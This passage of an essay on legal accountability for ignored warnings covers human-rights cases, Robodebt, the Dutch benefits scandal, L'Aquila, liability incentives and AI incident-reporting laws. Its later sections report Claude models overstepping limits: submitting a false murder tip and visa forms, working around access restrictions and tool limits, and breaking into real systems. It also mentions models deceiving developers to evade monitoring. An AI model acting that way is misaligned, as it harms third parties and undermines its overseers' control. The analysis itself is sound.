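The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, requires states to protect life, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to officials who were warned. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of worrying behaviour that the school reported to the police, he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and didn't take reasonable steps within their powers.

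The Osmans lost on that point because the judges didn't think the police ever had enough evidence that lives were at immediate risk. The Court also said that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, who have to choose which of many dangers to act on.

In 1991 experts reported that nothing was preventing methane from building up in an Istanbul rubbish tip, and that it could explode. The methane exploded two years later, burying houses in the slum below and killing 39 people, including nine from Maşallah Öneryıldız's household. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of negligence but gave them suspended fines worth less than €10 each. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, both by ignoring the danger and by responding so feebly to the deaths. It added that a state may have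 to prosecute officials who fully understand a deadly risk from a dangerous activity and still don't use their powers.

These cases would help the victims of an AI system only if the danger was specific enough. A European police force that received a credible report of a user planning to attack a named school would have to act on it. It's less clear what an agency would owe if it learned that an amateur could use a model to make poison gas. The model is dangerous, like the rubbish tip, but the people at risk don't live beside it, and no one knows when an attack might come, or whether one will. The European Court has not decided such a case.

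### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. It used simple automation, not AI. A computer compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records, and often assumed that they had earned that annual income evenly through the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other six. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the government told her to pay some of them back.

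The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and took over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme (RNZ, 2023).

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, went ahead with its proposal. Mark Withnell, one of its general managers, knew of the legal advice and misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, Information Age reports.

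The Australian Public Service Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, failed in 2017 to make sure that anyone sought legal advice on the scheme, to respond properly to some whistleblowers, or to tell her minister about legal academics' criticism. Her successor, Renée Leon, told the national ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". When the government's top legal adviser later gave an opinion on whether the scheme was lawful, Leon was slow to pass it on and to stop the averaging.

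The Commission found that 12 public servants, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still in the public service, one of whom retired before the penalty took effect. The other eight had already left, so the Commission couldn't punish them. They only have to disclose the findings, if asked, when they seek government work in the next five years.

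In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They were Withnell and Serena Wilson, who had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission didn't send either case to prosecutors, because a criminal court couldn't hear the key admissions they had made to investigators and the remaining evidence was too weak. Inquiries often face this trade-off, since compelling officials to answer questions helps the public find out what happened but may make it impossible to convict anyone.

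Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, was the social services minister behind the Robodebt proposal. The royal commission referred him for allegedly letting Cabinet be misled (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026). The anti-corruption body cleared him and blamed his departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The Public Service Commission was stricter with civil servants, writing that "'but I wasn't told' does not cut it". This is partly because corruption in these cases meant deliberately misleading people, while the code of conduct also requires care. But nobody applied a comparable standard of care to the minister.

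The public paid for nearly all of the redress for Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the officials themselves lost very little. The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 a person. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay A$475 million more, after the victims' lawyers used the royal commission's evidence of what officials knew to reopen the case.

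### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to demand back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a self-learning computer model to choose which claims to check, and not having Dutch nationality counted as a risk factor.

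Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, examined the case of about 300 families who had used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. She wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice and did little to make it known. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, but the families waited years for it. Palmen's memo became public only in October 2020.

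A parliamentary committee reported two months later that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". Early estimates put their number at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised around 40,000 as victims. Many lost their homes or jobs, and the authorities took more than 1,000 of their children into care.

The committee also blamed judges and legislators. Parliament had passed a law with no exception for hardship, and until 2019 the highest administrative court agreed that parents who had made small mistakes had to repay everything. A tax inspector could therefore say that he was applying the law as the courts understood it. Palmen's superiors had less of an excuse, because their own lawyer had told them that the Eindhoven cases were unlawful.

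The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019, and the whole government followed in January 2021. That month prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. They saw no sign that individual officials had committed a crime, and Dutch law makes the tax office, as part of the state, immune from prosecution. The data protection authority, also part of the state, later fined the tax office €6.45 million in two cases over its use of personal data. Mark Rutte, who had resigned as prime minister, won the March 2021 election and stayed in office until 2024. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

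### The L'Aquila trial

Prosecutors in Italy were much harsher with officials and scientists after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had frightened the city for months, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March the government's civil protection agency held a meeting in the city, attended by six scientists and the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Shortly beforehand, De Bernardinis told a television reporter that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

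Prosecutors in L'Aquila charged seven men with manslaughter for assessing the earthquake risk superficially and giving the public false reassurance. The prosecutors accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but many news reports wrongly said that a court had convicted scientists for failing to predict it. Families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives of 29 of the dead said that the experts' message had persuaded the victims to stay inside.

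In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It held that they had not given the reassurance. It judged their assessment by the science of the time, which offered no reliable way to tell whether small tremors would lead to a large one. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

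The appeal judges' distinction is fairer than the first verdict, which Bernstein blamed on hindsight. An official who honestly says he doesn't know leaves people to take their own precautions, but one who claims to know that they are safe may persuade them to stop, and so help cause the harm. A minister who read the memo and then told the public that the poison gas model was harmless would likewise have done something worse than fail to act. He would still have little to fear from a damages suit in the United States, because the Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation.

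### Broken rules, unused powers and missing laws

An official who knows of an AI danger can fail by breaking a mandatory rule, by declining to use a power, or, if she is a legislator, by not legislating. Courts can deal with a broken rule most easily. If a statute required an agency to suspend any model that failed a specified safety test, and an official filed the failed result without suspending the model, the victims' families could rely on *Berkovitz v. United States*.

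Few AI laws give officials duties like that. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to review the incident reports it receives from developers, but doesn't say what the office must do about them. Under a general California statute, a public body can be liable for breaching a mandatory duty designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, but it is immune for failing to adopt or enforce a law. So a victim's family might have a claim if the office never opened a report, but probably not if it read the report and took no action.

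Legislators could turn more of these powers into duties, but a rule exact enough to bind an official may soon be out of date, because models and tests change within months. They could avoid most of this problem with a modest duty, requiring a regulator that receives evidence of a grave danger to give a written answer, with reasons, within 30 days. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to show that somebody had made that decision.

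Canada shows how hard it is to blame anyone for a missing law. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which would have required companies to reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems and tell a minister if one was likely to cause material harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. The next government didn't revive it. In June 2025, the same month that OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada should focus less on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He also doubted that restrictions would work while the United States and China resisted them.

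Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that the shooting revealed a failure by Parliament, because it had never set out what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour. She points out that banks must report suspected money laundering. That is a fair criticism of the law, but it doesn't follow that the lapsed bill would have saved anyone. It required companies to notify a minister, not the police. The government had also said that it wouldn't take effect before 2025, after a long process of writing regulations, so it might not have been in force when OpenAI reviewed the account. (Bill C-34, introduced after the shooting, doesn't expressly require reports to the police either.)

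The European Union passed the AI Act, then postponed part of it. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force six days before that date moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Several member states had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for European businesses.

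The missing standards are a reasonable ground for some delay, since a company can't easily follow a rule that nobody has spelled out. But the high-risk category includes AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, and after the Dutch scandal, no European government can say that it didn't foresee the harm such systems can do. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to these systems, but the Dutch tax office broke those laws for years before anyone fined it. By McMahan's test, postponing the new rules only allows harm, because the rules had not yet begun to protect anybody. Legislators who voted for the delay still need a justification, though it can be weaker than the one they would need for repealing a working safeguard.

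### Why legislators mostly answer to voters

Courts rarely punish legislators for failing to act, and for good reasons. A judge can compare an official's conduct with a rule, but there is no agreed standard for which laws a parliament should have passed by a given date. Hundreds of members share the decision, and each can say that their own vote would not have changed the result. Legislators also have to choose which dangers to address. A parliament that spent its year on AI might have neglected hospitals, and voters, not judges, are supposed to decide whether it chose well. Most democracies also protect members from being sued over their votes.

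Governments can sometimes be held responsible for failing to legislate when a higher law already required them to. The EU's top court held in *Francovich* (1991) that Italy could owe damages to workers for failing to carry out a directive that protected their wages. A member state that misses the 9 December 2026 deadline for the new product liability directive could face similar claims from people injured by AI systems. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by lacking an adequate legal framework to limit climate change. Lawyers may try the same argument about AI, but the Swiss case relied on decades of scientific agreement and on targets that Switzerland had itself accepted, and AI policy has little of either.

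Voters are a weak substitute for courts when the harm hasn't happened yet. In a 2009 article, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A legislator who prevents an AI disaster can expect little credit for it. One who ignored the warnings may have left office by the time the disaster happens. If he is still in office, voters will also judge him on other issues, such as taxes and schools.

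Public records can improve political accountability. Voters can't punish a minister for ignoring a warning they have never heard of, and both Palmen's memo and the Australian legal advice stayed out of public view for years.

### Britain's proposed duty of candour

Britain is considering a law against official concealment, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. Its informal name, the Hillsborough Law, comes from a 1989 crush at a football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool fans. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. A dispute over the intelligence services had delayed the bill until ministers included individual officers but gave them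 secure procedures for disclosing sensitive information (Markson, 2026, *Duty of candour*). UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as in the Lords on 26 November.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require officials and public bodies to tell an inquiry or inquest if they had relevant information, and to give it all the help they reasonably could. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), anyone who broke this duty in order to obstruct the investigation would face a maximum sentence of two years. A separate offence of misleading the public through serious dishonesty would carry the same maximum. The notes include the example of a department that covers up the harm its policy is doing, which describes much of what happened in Robodebt.

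The duty can also extend to private companies. A firm that supplied software to a public body could have to disclose what it knew if defects in the software seriously affected the public. An AI developer that sold the government a benefits system would probably be covered.

Candour to an inquiry comes too late for the people already hurt, though it may discourage officials from ignoring a warning they know will come out. Another part of the bill punishes inaction directly. An official whose job includes a duty to prevent death or serious injury could go to prison for up to 14 years for breaching it. She must have done so intentionally or recklessly, caused a significant risk of such harm, and fallen far below the standard that could reasonably be expected of her. The Ministry has in mind people such as police officers and firefighters, and says that honest mistakes and finely balanced decisions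 won't count. The offence probably wouldn't cover a civil servant who reads reports about AI models, unless Parliament gave her post a clear duty to protect life.

The bill imposes a duty of candour on government ministers but exempts Parliament. A minister told the House of Lords in February that MPs and peers would be subject to the two offences that replace misconduct in public office (Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2026). Neither offence would make it a crime to hear a warning about AI and decide not to legislate.

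## How liability for knowledge affects the search for risks

If only people who knew of a danger can be held liable, companies have a financial reason not to look for one. Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own safety work. Adam Raine's parents can cite 377 flagged messages only because OpenAI's software scanned for talk of self-harm, and the Tumbler Ridge families can say that the company knew about the shooter only because its staff read her chats. A rival that monitored nothing would have left the people it harmed with much less evidence to use in court.

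### When it pays not to test

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault. If left unrepaired, the fault will cause $100 million of harm to other people. A $2 million study would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $20 million.

If the company is liable only for faults it knew about, skipping the study costs it nothing. Running the study costs $2 million, and there is a 30% chance that the company will then have to pay for the repair, which brings the average total to $8 million. The company is therefore better off skipping the study, even though this costs the victims an average of $30 million.

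Under strict liability, the company owes the $100 million whether or not it knew of the risk. Skipping the study now costs the company $30 million on average, while running it still costs $8 million, so the company saves money by testing.

The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't cover a company that avoids investigating a fault it thinks 30% likely, because the doctrine requires a belief that the fault is highly probable.

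### Evidence that companies avoid research

In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at the cigarette maker Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that executives had feared the results would hurt them in lawsuits. Industry lawyers had also warned in writing that nicotine research endangered the industry's position in court.

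A more recent example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked its research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and politicians and claimants used it against the company. In 2025 current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta's lawyers had responded by screening, editing and sometimes vetoing research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That October a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that Meta couldn't keep some of its lawyers' advice secret, because the lawyers appeared to have told researchers to block or change findings to limit liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

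Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in a 1997 article, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, that liability can discourage companies from testing their chemicals. A claimant has to prove that a chemical made her ill, and often the manufacturer never ran the study that could prove it. The following year, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that 43% of the chemicals made or imported in the largest volumes had no basic toxicity data, and only 7% had a full set. But testing costs money, so many companies might have skipped it even if nobody could sue them.

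This is good evidence that lawyers at some companies have discouraged research, but weak evidence of how often it happens. Most of the documents come from companies already accused of wrongdoing, and nobody has a reliable count of the studies that lawyers prevented.

AI companies could respond in the same way, by reviewing fewer of their users' conversations. Lior expects that even a narrow duty to report dangerous users would probably lead companies to make conversations inaccessible unless software had flagged them, which would also protect users' privacy.

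### A duty to test

The court in *Borel* held that a manufacturer must test its products as thoroughly as the danger warrants, so the law already covers more than known faults. In the example, a company that skipped the study would be negligent under Learned Hand's test, because spending $8 million would have prevented $30 million of harm.

The victims would still have to show what the missing study would have found. If their chance of winning is below about 27%, skipping the study remains cheaper for the company. Judges could help by presuming that the study would have revealed the fault and letting the company try to prove otherwise.

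A regulator could instead fine companies that skip a required test, but in this example the fine would have to exceed $8 million to work. With a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, the company would still be better off not testing. The regulator would also have to check the quality of the test, because the company could otherwise run a $100,000 study that catches the fault one time in ten. That study would cost it only $700,000 on average, including repairs.

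### Strict liability for AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts treat blasting with explosives. A court wouldn't have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, which helps when the developer knows far more about testing than the judge does.

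Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a weakness in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, but a developer bankrupted by the disaster would pay very little of the damage. If the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk and would have a reason to reduce it.

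This would be a large change in US law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature might be able to avoid the constitutional limit by creating its own penalty. But someone would still have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and experts' estimates of AI risks can differ more than a hundredfold.

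Strict liability also depends on victims finding out who hurt them and on the company being able to pay. If the victims have only a one in four chance of tracing the harm to the agent, the company expects to pay $7.5 million for skipping the study, which is less than the $8 million cost of running it. A start-up with $25 million in assets faces the same figures, because it can't lose more than it has. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, which helps with the ability to pay but not with tracing the harm.

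Companies have even less reason to investigate harm that has already happened. Suppose the agent has done its $100 million of damage and the victims have a one in four chance of tracing it to the company. The company expects to pay $25 million if it stays quiet and $100 million if it investigates and publishes the results. Strict liability doesn't change which option is cheaper, but a penalty of more than $300 million for concealment would.

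Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar whose work Mukherjee and Chang cite, argues that a company's criminal liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. If this approach were applied to AI companies, one that looked for the damage its systems caused and reported it would compensate the victims and pay no further penalty.

### Protecting internal reviews and later repairs

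Companies often ask for their safety reviews to stay out of court, so that staff can write frankly. A 2005 US law gives this protection to the analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but not to patients' ordinary medical records. Other industries have had less success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews because it thought companies already had good reasons to carry them out.

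Whether it helps to protect a company's study of its AI agent from use as evidence depends on the liability rule. If the company is liable only for faults it knew about, and nobody can use the study to prove what it knew, it can find a fault through the study and leave it unrepaired. Protection then removes the incentive to repair the agent and still gives the company no reason to test it.

Under strict liability, keeping a company's safety study out of court can encourage testing. Suppose the repair fails one time in five, and a jury that sees the study will add $300 million in punitive damages because the company knew about the fault. Testing then costs the company $32 million on average, slightly more than the $30 million it expects to pay if it stays ignorant. If the study stays out of court, testing costs $14 million on average.

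| Rule | Expected cost of skipping the study | Expected cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known faults | $0 | $8 million |
| The same, with a $1 million fine for not testing | $1 million | $8 million |
| Strict liability | $30 million | $8 million |
| Strict liability, with a one in four chance of tracing the harm | $7.5 million | $8 million |
| Strict liability, with an unreliable repair and punitive damages | $30 million | $32 million |
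| The same, with the study kept out of court | $30 million | $14 million |

A better solution is to bar punitive damages against a company that tested properly, seriously tried to fix the problem, and warned people about the remaining risk. Victims could still see the study, and a company that buried the results would get no protection.

The rule against using later repairs as evidence protects a company that repairs its AI agent after an accident. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of losing a $100 million suit, and evidence of the repair would raise this to 75%. Without the rule, the repair would add $25 million to its expected damages. The federal version of the rule applies to claims about defective products as well as negligence, but many courts still admit the company's investigation of the accident. The rule therefore encourages repairs more than investigations, and it does nothing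 to encourage testing before the first accident.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

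The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing them.

A pilot who reports gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she filed the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and she had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and violations that show a lack of competence don't qualify. The immunity covers only the FAA's penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue.

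NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The system has plainly led people to report, but its effect on accidents is harder to measure because flying has become safer for many reasons, including better engines and collision alarms, and voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found in existing safety data that helicopters and commercial aircraft there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

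AI companies could copy much of this. An engineer who accidentally left a monitor off during a test could report it to a government institute that has no power to fine anyone. The immunity would need tighter limits for companies than for individuals, because a company could otherwise report a fault every month and never fix it. The FAA's five-year condition would help prevent that.

### Laws that require incident reports

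California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

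New York's RAISE Act uses a similar definition but allows only 72 hours for reporting. The fines under both laws, at most $3 million per violation, are too small to outweigh what a developer would lose by admitting to a serious accident.

California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses this problem. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can ask what a company did to find incidents, as well as whether it reported the ones it found.

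Aviation learns mostly from near misses, but these laws largely leave it to the developer to decide whether to report those.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Little of what Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 seems to fall under such laws, because nobody was hurt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get round limits in their own tools. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

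One of the forms was on a Philadelphia website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages, wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was labelled as spam and had never reached a detective.

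Claude had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and switched off live internet access for its internal tests. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The response was mostly critical. US authorities objected that Anthropic had taken two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The visa applications prompted the first action of a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. A week later the task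 force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

If Anthropic had said nothing, the police would probably never have noticed the tip. A company that expects only criticism for admitting such problems might not look for them next time. But the complaint about the delay was fair, since a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time and upset a family. The best response is to criticise the delay and credit the company for the search. The federal order helps candid companies a little because it also applies to their competitors.

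An earlier investigation shows how much the findings depend on the thoroughness of the search. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR.

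Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. A company that had stopped after the first scan could have truthfully said it knew of only three break-ins. Sharing records with an outsider helped correct the number, which is a good reason to require it. If a model can review millions of transcripts, developers will find it harder to argue that a thorough search is too expensive. However, a model reviewing transcripts from similar models may miss things that a person would notice.

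### Telling the authorities first

A company that finds a danger doesn't always have to make it public immediately. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

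Neither company created the weaknesses, which are in the mathematics and have always existed. Finding them therefore exposed nobody at either company to blame, which makes this an easier case than a fault in a company's own product. The companies said they test for such abilities partly because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act".

Publishing the method immediately would have helped attackers more than the public. An ordinary bank customer can't replace her bank's encryption, but governments and software companies can move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The asbestos companies also kept a danger confidential, but from workers like Clarence Borel, who could have protected themselves by leaving their jobs.

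Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government made its first announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part in it, and that conflicting warnings that week unsettled markets. The companies tried to calm people by saying there was no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this claim while the details are secret.

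A company that tells the authorities first also relies on them to fix the problem. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years because it was useful for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. This time the agency has publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. A company that reports a weakness confidentially should still tell officials at the start how long it will wait before warning the public that the weakness exists.
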